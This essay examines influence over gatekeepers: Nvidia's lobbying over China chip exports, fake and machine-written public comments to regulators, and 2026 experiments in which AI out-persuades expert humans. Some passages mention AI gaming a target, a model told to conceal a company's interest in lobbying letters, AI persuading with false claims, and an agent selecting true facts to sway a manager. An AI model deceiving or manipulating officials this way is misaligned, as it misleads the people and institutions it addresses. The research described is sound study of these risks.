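Huang met Trump and Republican senators in Washington early that December. Within a week, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, whose peak processing speed is more than six times the H20's, to approved customers in China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Huang and Trump brokered the arrangement. The chips would pass through the United States on their way to China so the government could collect a 25% tariff. This made the payment an import tax, which the Constitution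 allows.

That autumn, the Senate's version of the yearly defence bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their products to American buyers before selling them to China. Nvidia opposed the Act, and congressional leaders left it out of the final bill.

### The arguments for and against selling

Nvidia mainly argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Developers write AI software to suit particular chips, and most of them use Nvidia's tools. If Chinese developers keep doing so, the United States can later withhold technology they rely on. If they cannot buy Nvidia's chips, they will write for Chinese ones, and Chinese chipmakers will gain the customers and experience they need to compete abroad. In April 2026 Huang called conceding the market "a disservice to our country". *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman,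 2026) describes his more modest position at a Senate hearing that December, where he argued that older generations of American technology should be free to compete abroad if the government permits it. This is the strongest version of the argument, because America could keep its lead while Chinese chipmakers still faced foreign competition at home.

A ban on chip sales to China would also cost Nvidia revenue that helps pay for its research. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If Chinese companies can buy good enough chips at home, a ban would cost America these sales and do little to slow China down.

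Opponents reply that Chinese AI developers lack compute more than anything else, so American rules can do the most to preserve a lead by restricting it. Even an incomplete ban is useful, because a developer with fewer or slower chips can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. The same chips can train a shopping assistant or a system for choosing military targets, and American officials cannot see what a data centre in China is running. They add that advanced chips are scarce, so a chip sold to China may be one that an American company would have bought.

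Nvidia's account of its finances supports the argument about scarcity. When the company stopped shipping H200s to China in November 2026, Colette Kress, then its acting chief executive, said a backlog of demand for newer chips would keep overall revenue from suffering. A company with more orders than it can fill loses less by giving up one customer. But older and newer chips use partly different components, so giving up an H200 doesn't free the capacity for exactly one newer chip.

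The Chinese government refused most deliveries of the H200 after Washington had allowed them, which is the best evidence on dependence. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better American hardware. This supports Nvidia's claim that China is serious about substitutes, but it is stronger evidence against the claim that sales would keep China dependent, because a government that foresees dependence can limit its purchases.

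### What the licences let through

The Commerce Department approved licences for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to figures the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November 2026. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. All three companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), though some approved buyers were added to the list only after their licences were granted. The listings suggest that one part of the government was worried about customers whom another part was approving, though they don't show that the chips would have gone to the army.

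The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If they are right, the staff were slowing sales that their own chief wanted to go through. The approvals covered only about a quarter of the 3.4 million chips that companies had asked to send, though the committee's figures don't show how much of the rest BIS refused and how much was still waiting.

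Nvidia had shipped few of the approved chips by 14 July, when Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which required its own import licences and granted them case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that each company had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside mainland China.

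China's government thus acted as a second gatekeeper, and after December 2025 it held back H200 sales for longer than any American body did. It had its own information and very different interests. But it was protecting Chinese chipmakers and could have allowed the sales whenever that suited those companies, so Americans worried about China's military had no reason to rely on it. Medicare's refusal to pay for aducanumab was a more reliable check on the FDA, because Medicare was at least supposed to serve the same patients as the FDA.

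### Routes that needed no licence

A Chinese company can use advanced chips without importing them by renting time on chips in Singapore or Malaysia. American rules largely didn't restrict this until November 2026, when BIS issued a rule to close the gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American and meets certain conditions. The rule can work only if data centres know who their customers are, which makes identity checks by cloud providers part of export control.

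The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, forecast that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Licensed sales to China, at $2.4 billion a quarter, would have come to less than $10 billion a year. The forecast is uncertain, and some of the revenue at risk comes from customers with no link to China. Even so, the trade that the rules had previously left open was probably worth several times as much as the licences that Nvidia and its critics had argued about in public.

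The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announcement *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies don't usually name someone else as the writer of their rules. Perhaps the White House no longer trusted BIS with the task, or perhaps BIS's leaders wanted companies to blame someone else. Either way, other parts of the executive stepped in after BIS, the usual gatekeeper, had not acted.

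Smugglers avoid the gatekeeper. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia's chips were reaching China illegally. He said this happened after Nvidia had sold the chips to computer makers, and that the final users were "not my customers". In his view, Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them.

One proposed remedy is the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a physicist by training and a co-sponsor of the bill, said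 Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it.

Foster's account is weaker evidence than the emails in the Boeing case. Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing, the company did not respond to requests for comment, and a trade association may take a position that not every member shares. A technology can also be technically possible but untested on millions of chips. But at the December hearing, Huang promoted Fleet Intelligence, an Nvidia technology for verifying the identity and location of chips, as a way to detect smuggling, though he noted that some customers and countries might not accept it. That makes the association's doubts about feasibility harder to believe. Foster could learn more than the public statement revealed because he put technical questions to the company's own people.

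### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned. He had admitted to an extramarital affair after media reports linked him to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American authorities were investigating over chip smuggling. US officials reportedly suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Beijing calls the allegations unsubstantiated, and Jensen Huang testified that he had never seen any sign of such ties, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or Nvidia.

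Eleven days later the board reinstated him. Nvidia said that input from "senior levels of the United States government" had made the board confident that his return posed no national security risk. Trump had called Huang twice while he was away, and Vice-President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the directors. *How Jensen Huang's Nvidia return could deepen US rift* (2026) reports that Trump took credit, saying "I convinced them".

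So the head of the government that licenses Nvidia's exports had lobbied Nvidia's board on behalf of its chief executive, Huang, but his support did not extend to loosening the rules. On the day Huang returned, Washington put Megaspeed and a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba on its trade blacklist. AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) describes a far more restrictive business environment than when he left. Nvidia had already stopped shipping licensed chips to China.

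Within a week of Huang leaving, the government had issued a strict rule and Nvidia had given up the sales he had long defended. His influence may have delayed the rule, but the order of events can't establish that. The scandal that removed him also made chip smuggling a national story, and officials could hardly have drafted a long and technical rule in three days. The rule also stayed in force when he came back.

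### How much was persuasion?

Researchers measured the returns on lobbying for the 2004 tax holiday by comparing hundreds of firms. The effect of lobbying is harder to measure in Nvidia's case, because one President made a few decisions about one dominant seller, and several explanations predict the same decisions.

The evidence for persuasion is that Huang had unusual access and that officials adopted his reasoning. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology, which is Nvidia's argument about dependence. But officials also use a company's arguments to justify decisions they made for other reasons. Lutnick gave another reason that month, when he tied renewed H20 sales to a deal over rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers needed and China controlled.

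Trade bargaining explains the summer reversal at least as well as Huang's meeting does. It may also explain part of the H200 decision, which came a few weeks after Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed a trade truce. In both cases Nvidia benefited from making chips that Beijing was thought to want, whether or not Huang persuaded anyone.

Government revenue is less likely to have been the main cause. A 25% tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would bring in $600 million a quarter, which is very little compared with a federal budget of several trillion dollars a year. The revenue may have mattered more as a political defence, since Trump could present the sales as a deal that gave the public a share. If Trump's account is right, the clearest single effect of anything Huang said was to reduce the H20 payment from 20% to 15%, after Trump had already become willing to allow those sales.

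Critics suggest that Trump also had a financial motive. He owns between $11 million and $55 million of Nvidia stock, according to a Reuters review cited in China Money Network's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention* (2026). Senator Chuck Schumer accused him of putting his own finances before national security. A White House spokesperson said that outside institutions manage the holdings and that Trump and his family cannot direct them. The holdings give him an interest in Nvidia's success but don't show that it affected a decision.

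Figures for lobbying expenditure would not show how much Huang's own persuasion contributed. American disclosure reports give a company's spending for each quarter and the public bodies it contacted, but they don't list individual meetings. A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of his time on lobbying need not register as a lobbyist. The spending total can therefore miss most of the value of a conversation between Huang and the President. AMD also won permission to sell AI chips in China, which is another reason not to credit everything to Huang.

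Huang's access probably affected the terms, and perhaps the timing, of decisions that Trump had other reasons to make. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained barred from sale to China throughout. This does not yet meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for regulatory capture, because nobody has shown that the company's actions, rather than the President's own aims, changed the policy.

### Congress tries again

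Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that members of Congress moved in July 2026 to add three export-control measures to the next defence bill. One was the Chip Security Act. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. An attempt to pass the GAIN AI Act as part of a defence bill had failed a year earlier.

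This time the scandal helped the chip measures. Huang's reinstatement angered members of both parties, and Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, called Nvidia and Megaspeed "just the tip of the iceberg", according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026). On 3 December, the day Huang testified, the Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the measures needed to be added to the defence bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The bill's final text had still not appeared on 4 December.

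Including the measures in the annual defence bill gives them some of the protection that the all-or-nothing vote gave to base closures. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, and a President who disliked the chip rules would have to veto the whole bill to block them. The measures are easier to remove earlier, while a few leaders are still settling the text, which is when the GAIN AI Act was dropped.

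Even if the AI Overwatch Act becomes law, it will mostly preserve a limit that the administration already observes. BIS could go on licensing the H200 case by case, because it is a generation older than Blackwell. But for 18 months, Nvidia could not win permission to sell Blackwell chips to China by meeting the President or offering a share of the revenue. It would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

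## Machine-written letters and comments sent to public bodies

Most people who want to change an American regulation have to write to the agency drafting it. A 2002 law requires agencies to accept these letters online, so a computer program can send them in large numbers and under other people's names. Language models can now make each letter different.

### How notice and comment works

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency that wants to make a rule publishes a proposal and invites written comments, a procedure called notice and comment. Weiss explains in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that the agency must consider all relevant comments and justify its final rule in light of them, but need not follow any of them. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer comments in federal jobs, write in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026)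 that the Act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

Agencies should therefore weigh comments by their substance rather than count them like votes. One letter showing that an agency has miscalculated a cost should count for more than a million letters saying that the rule is bad. An agency that ignores a substantive comment can lose in court, so a good argument can help the person who made it even if it doesn't persuade the officials. Weiss notes that courts had blocked federal decisions on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, in three states where officials had not dealt with comments of this kind.

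Large numbers of comments still attract attention. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) describes notice and comment as a once staid process, dominated by insiders, that now sometimes draws millions of comments. Marcum and Paine counted the comments published on regulations.gov, the website most federal agencies use, and found that the average rose from about 46,000 a year in 2000–07 to 1.52 million a year in 2016–25. Much of the increase came from a few proposals that attracted organised campaigns. Marcum and Paine warn that when the total is high, officials can miss the few comments that would help them improve the rule.

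### The net neutrality comments of 2017

The largest of these campaigns took place on the website of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The proposal drew more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

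About 8.5 million of the fake comments came from a campaign that the broadband industry paid for. Common Dreams (2021), quoting the attorney general's report, puts the campaign's cost at $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment. The money went through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members included AT&T, Comcast and Charter. It was used to pay lead generators, marketing firms that collect the details of possible customers, to recruit supporters with gift cards and prize draws. Nearly all of these firms made up the supporters' responses instead.

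The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. If the companies didn't know, the lead generators behaved like an AI agent that cheats to meet its target when nobody asked it to cheat. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million.

Most of the other fake comments supported keeping the rules. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The two sides had such similar numbers of fakes that an official who believed they were real would have learned very little about public opinion.

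The FCC voted 3–2 for repeal in December 2017. The chairman, Ajit Pai, already favoured repeal (Today's General Counsel, *AG Report*, 2021), so the fake comments probably didn't change the result. Weiss also cites text analyses which found that only about 800,000 comments were likely to be unique and authentic. By some estimates more than 99% of those opposed repeal, so a commission that followed the genuine comments would have kept the rules. The attorney general's report claimed only that many of the fakes gave the repeal "cover". Apparent public support may be useful even to a commission that has already made up its mind.

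Many of the fake comments were crude, written by a program that built each sentence from interchangeable phrases. One comment might begin "I strongly" and another "I'd like to". A sentence with eight parts and three options for each has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ versions, but they all share a structure, which researchers later used to identify the fakes.

### Three early tests of language models

In October 2019, Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested whether a language model could avoid leaving such a pattern. Idaho had asked the federal government for permission to add work requirements to its Medicaid programme, and a government website was collecting comments. Weiss gathered comments about similar plans in 17 other states, replaced the place names with Idaho ones, and used the edited comments to further train the smallest version of GPT-2, a free OpenAI model.

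The model produced 179,034 comments. Weiss read about 2,000, kept the 1,001 he found most coherent and relevant, and had a program submit them over four days from an old laptop. After 897 comments, the website began blocking the laptop, so the program sent the rest through internet addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. His comments made up 55% of all comments on Idaho's proposal. He then told the government which ones were his and withdrew them.

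Weiss also paid people online to guess whether a comment came from a human or a bot. The 108 who had first shown that they could spot obvious machine text were right 49.63% of the time, no better than chance. The result overstates GPT-2's ability, because Weiss had already discarded about half of the output he read, and because short comments contain fewer clues. Officials whose job is to read Medicaid comments might also have done better. But GPT-2 was very weak compared with current models, which would need far less help.

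Some of Weiss's comments contained invented experience, such as 35 years as a social worker in Idaho. This is a bigger problem for an agency than machine authorship, because officials can seldom check a stranger's account of her clients, while they can assess an argument about the cost of paperwork whoever wrote it.

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested machine-written letters on real politicians. They sent 32,398 emails to 7,132 state legislators, according to The Intermountain's *Probably needs to be a law* (2023). Students wrote half of the emails and GPT-3 wrote the other half, as The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* explains. The emails took positions on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes.

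Kreps and Kriner compared how often legislators replied to emails written by students and by a machine, reasoning that a busy legislator would not answer a plainly robotic message. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports almost identical reply rates on gun control and health policy. On education, the machine's emails received more replies, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Across all six issues, legislators seemed to find the machine's emails almost as credible as the students'.

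A reply takes little effort, and the experiment did not measure whether any legislator changed a vote. A live conversation would also let an AI answer the reader's objections, which an email does not. Still, the reply rates suggest that an office that tallies letters for and against a bill would have counted many of the machine-written emails as coming from voters.

Nay (2023), in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, tested language models on an earlier stage of lobbying, working out what to ask for. He gave each model a bill's summary and a company's description of its business, and asked whether the bill was relevant to the company. Always answering no would have been right for 70.9% of the 485 bill-company pairs. OpenAI's newest model at the time scored 75.1%, about 20 more correct answers than always answering no, and the version before it scored 52.2%.

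When the model classified a bill as relevant, it drafted a letter to the bill's sponsor. Its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, warmly supported a plan for Medicare to negotiate lower drug prices. Nay then added to the model's instructions that the company wanted to maximise profits and generally disliked regulation. He also told the model to give broader reasons for its proposals and not to reveal that they were meant to help the company. The second letter still praised the bill but called for Medicare to consider research and marketing costs when negotiating.

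The concealment came from Nay's instructions, so in a real campaign the person directing the model would be responsible for it. Nay did not test whether the letters would persuade anyone. *LegalBench* (2023), a collection of tests of legal reasoning, later adopted his bill-picking task. *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying* (2024) assembled a larger set of 936 bills to study how models phrase changes to legislation.

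Nay thought cheap drafting could help charities and individuals who cannot afford lobbyists. He also suspected that campaign donations have more influence than any letter. He worried most that firms would supervise AI lobbying less and less, and that it might gradually move the law away from what citizens want, even if no AI system had goals of its own.

### Southern California's gas-appliance rules

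The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have encouraged households to replace gas heaters with electric heat pumps. The rules would have set manufacturers targets for selling electric models and charged them a fee on each gas one. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths.

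Items on the board's agenda usually attract a handful of comments, but more than 20,000 emails opposed the rules, and the board rejected the rules 7 to 5. GovTech's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, which reprints a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, did not answer questions about who paid. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas.

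It is uncertain whether AI wrote any of the emails. Despite the headline, it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, according to the investigation. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI tools in this campaign but confirmed that the company offers them to clients.

There is better evidence that some of the senders were not genuine. The district's staff contacted 172 people whose names were on the emails. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. Five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were false, and people whose names had been misused may have been more likely to answer. Staff also found several messages from one CiviClick address under different names. Another email thanked the district's executive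 officer for opposing a rule that his staff had written.

Klink says the campaign informed residents about the cost of the rules and made it easy for them to contact the board. According to Clevinger, CiviClick approached more than half a million people, so about one in 25 would have had to respond, which is believable. In *How a David vs. Goliath Policy Fight in California*, a sponsored article in Campaigns & Elections, Klink said the firm had guaranteed results in advance. When the district amended the rules halfway through, he ran the campaign again and got three times as many emails. He said they had made "a massive difference in turning the tide".

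A sponsored article is a poor source for how well a campaign worked. People inside the agency also told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the vote, but the board was under other pressure too. Klink himself counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups among the opponents. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if the board penalised gas appliances. Floodlight's *The gas lobby is weakening Southern California's boldest clean-air plan in decades* reports that a coalition including the gas utility had already weakened and delayed the rules before the vote. About 250 people joined the board's meeting, and Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026) considered the speakers on both sides to be real people.

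Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so either the emails or the prosecutor's threat could have decided it by swaying only two people. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate the campaign. *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) describes the request. Its publisher, Sierra Club, had supported the rules. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case that spring.

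### Other campaigns, and a faulty counter

CiviClick had also sent emails to officials in North Carolina in support of a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners replied to the apparent constituents, who said they had not sent the messages. Carolina Political Review's *A fossil fuel company attempted to fake a grassroots movement* (2025) quotes CiviClick's claim that legislative staff are 86% less likely to flag its AI-generated messages as form emails. Varied wording did not prevent the commissioners from finding out, because they contacted the supposed senders.

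Some campaigns are much smaller. A software company that uses AI sent at least 85 letters about a rule on gas water heaters to air regulators in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid for them. In spring 2026 the regulators' staff recommended delaying the rule by a year. The letters asked for more economic analysis, which staff might have thought reasonable whoever requested it. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) found that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of that year, but neither would say what the money was for. In August, SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reported seemingly fake comments against renewable energy in Ohio.

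Until September 2026, anyone could inflate comment counts on regulations.gov without writing the extra comments. The form for attaching a file asked how many people the comment represented, and the website added any answer up to 999,999 to the proposal's public total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on a proposal with 310 comments, whose public total passed a million by the next day. Journalists had reported about 500,000 comments on a proposed rule for federal grants, when the true number was nearer 165,000. The government has removed the question but has not corrected the old totals.

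### Screening the text or checking the sender

By June 2026 some agencies were considering systems to screen out text that AI might have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). This seems a poor defence, because Weiss's readers could not recognise the output of a model from 2019, and a filter would also screen out letters from honest people who had used AI to tidy them up. It could also make an agency miss a sound argument that the law requires it to consider.

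Checking the sender is more promising, and the Southern California district is considering a secure website for comments. The Brennan Center recommends accurate ways to verify that a person is present, along with more public hearings and surveys of people an agency already knows. It also wants agencies to have the power to disregard submissions that bots send fraudulently. But verification can exclude real people. If the district had ignored everyone who failed to confirm their email, it would have kept only two of the 172 senders it checked.

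Agencies can also make the number of letters matter less. The Environmental Protection Agency often publishes one letter to stand for thousands of identical ones. AI weakens this method because it can word every letter differently, but officials could group letters by argument instead. They may want AI to help with the sorting, but former federal officials warn that courts could overturn actions in which agencies have used AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

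The rules are still unsettled. California's 2019 law on bots requires automated accounts to identify themselves when they try to influence people about politics or sales, but it does not mention AI. Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) reports that the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, began seeking consultants in April for a project on processing comments. The Conference invited public comments in October.

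### Which bodies are most exposed

A flood of letters is most likely to work on officials who rarely receive many, who treat the number as a measure of public opinion and who can vote without answering each argument in writing. Local boards and state legislators often fit this description. The FCC did not fit it, and its majority had its own policy. The number of letters needed also depends on how many the body normally receives. Twenty thousand emails were extraordinary for an air-quality board but would hardly stand out in a national fight about internet policy.

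Federal agencies may be more exposed to a few very good comments, since they can lose a court case by answering a technical objection badly. Companies have long had an advantage because they hold the data and can pay experts to present it. Nay expected his model to do better with a company's internal records. An AI agent with access to them could find weaknesses in a proposal and draft detailed objections to each. If the objections were accurate, the agency would benefit from reading them, though answering them all could delay the rule. If they rested on figures that only the company could see, the agency would depend on the company as much as the FAA's training group depended on Boeing.

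## AI against expert human persuaders: the 2026 experiments

Kreps and Kriner compared GPT-3's emails with emails written by students, who were not professional persuaders. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) point out that earlier studies comparing AI with humans took their human messages from non-experts recruited online, whose writing can be poor. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and seven colleagues published a harder test, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which they revised in November. In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, including professionals. The AI systems were more persuasive than every group of humans they faced.

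### How the researchers measured persuasion

The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Other participants chatted with an AI about a neutral subject, because answers can drift between two surveys even if nobody tries to change them. The effect of persuasion is roughly

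$$(\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{persuasive chat}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{neutral chat}}$$

If average agreement rises from 40 to 54 after persuasive chats and from 40 to 41 after neutral ones, the effect is 13 percentage points (pp). The researchers also adjusted for the issue and for differences between persuaders. They preregistered all four experiments, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

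The human persuaders included randomly recruited laypeople, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, debaters who had competed at world championships, and 19 professional canvassers. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations each. The experts could prepare in advance and compete for £1,000 bonuses.

No individual human did better than the AI systems, which beat the random laypeople by 8.2 pp and the tournament winners by 5.6 pp. Estimates of their lead over the elite debaters range from 4.6 pp to 6.0 pp, and the higher figure comes from the first experiment alone. The canvassers shifted opinions by 6.9 pp compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems beat them by another 5.9 pp.

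### Why the researchers credit the volume of information

In the second experiment, debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The researchers also tested an AI limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before replying | Gap behind the unlimited AI |
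|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 pp |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 pp |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 pp |
| Unlimited AI | 294 | under 1 second | none |

Most of the gap remained after coaching, but the limited AI did no better than the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that the AI's advantage comes from delivering more information. The limit cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants also rated the limited AI's arguments as much weaker and said they learned less from it. Their sense of being understood fell only about half as much.

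The number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders. After adjusting for it, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between humans and AI. This evidence is correlational, and the limit on the AI's output changed length, speed and the number of claims together. The limit shows that the AI needed its high output to win, but not exactly why high output persuades. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular reader, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

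*Just the Facts* (2026) studied chats meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. The AI was much less persuasive when it was forbidden to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Asking it for the shortest persuasive replies roughly halved their length but had no detectable effect on persuasion. An AI that gave relevant facts without trying to persuade also did about as well as one that tried, so facts seem to matter more than length. This is compatible with the result of the debaters' experiment, because the limit there cut messages by about four-fifths, and a model that only has to halve its reply can drop the weakest material first.

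The chat platform also added to the humans' disadvantage because they could not paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. The researchers had a good reason for these limits, which was to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, but a lobbyist normally arrives with a prepared brief. If volume explains most of the AI's lead, an expert with a file of ready answers might reduce it.

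### Accurate and inaccurate claims

Participants in the 2026 experiments mostly could not tell which of a persuader's claims were false, which makes long lists of facts more worrying. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

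Pushing a model to be more persuasive can make it less accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the bots that gave the most information in an earlier study also gave the most misinformation. David Rand, a computational social scientist who worked on that study, said that lies are not more compelling than truth. A model pushed to make many claims may run out of good ones.

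Telling an AI to be accurate can help protect gatekeepers. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models allowed to lie could substantially strengthen or weaken belief in it. Telling them to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But this protects a gatekeeper only if whoever runs the AI gives the instruction, which an applicant who wants to mislead her will not do.

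Fact-checking also does little against an agent that selects which true statements to make. A manager could check all 37 of an agent's accurate statements about its workload and find nothing wrong. She would do better to ask what else could solve the problem.

### The donation experiment

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment used real money. Participants chatted for about ten minutes with an AI or a canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

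Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts from donors.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about real donations. AppcoUK's donors had given about £36 each on average, which supports the objection. Participants in the experiment were also giving away money they had only just received. The result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond ratings to small payments, but it is weaker evidence about budgets of thousands of dollars or about AI agents that have to find their own donors.

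### Months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated their views again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

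The lasting 1.9 pp suggests that participants had not merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. But most of the effect disappeared. That fading helps a voter who hears an argument in March and votes in November, but not a manager who approves a payment during the conversation. Waiting before she decides might help, but the follow-up doesn't show how much of the effect fades in a day or a week.

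### From paid volunteers to officials

The participants had agreed to talk to a stranger for pay. They had little at stake, did not have to justify their answers, had no colleagues to consult and heard nobody argue the other side. Each of these conditions made persuasion easier than it would be in a government office.

Some critics think getting people's attention is the greatest obstacle to AI persuasion outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted with chatbot texts before the 2026 midterm elections responded. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also considers persuasiveness the easy part. Linch places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in general, which he takes to include deception and building relationships.

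This objection is weaker for gatekeepers than for voters. Voters can ignore a text from a campaign, but an official who handles applications is paid to read them, so an applicant starts with some of the attention that campaigns struggle to get.

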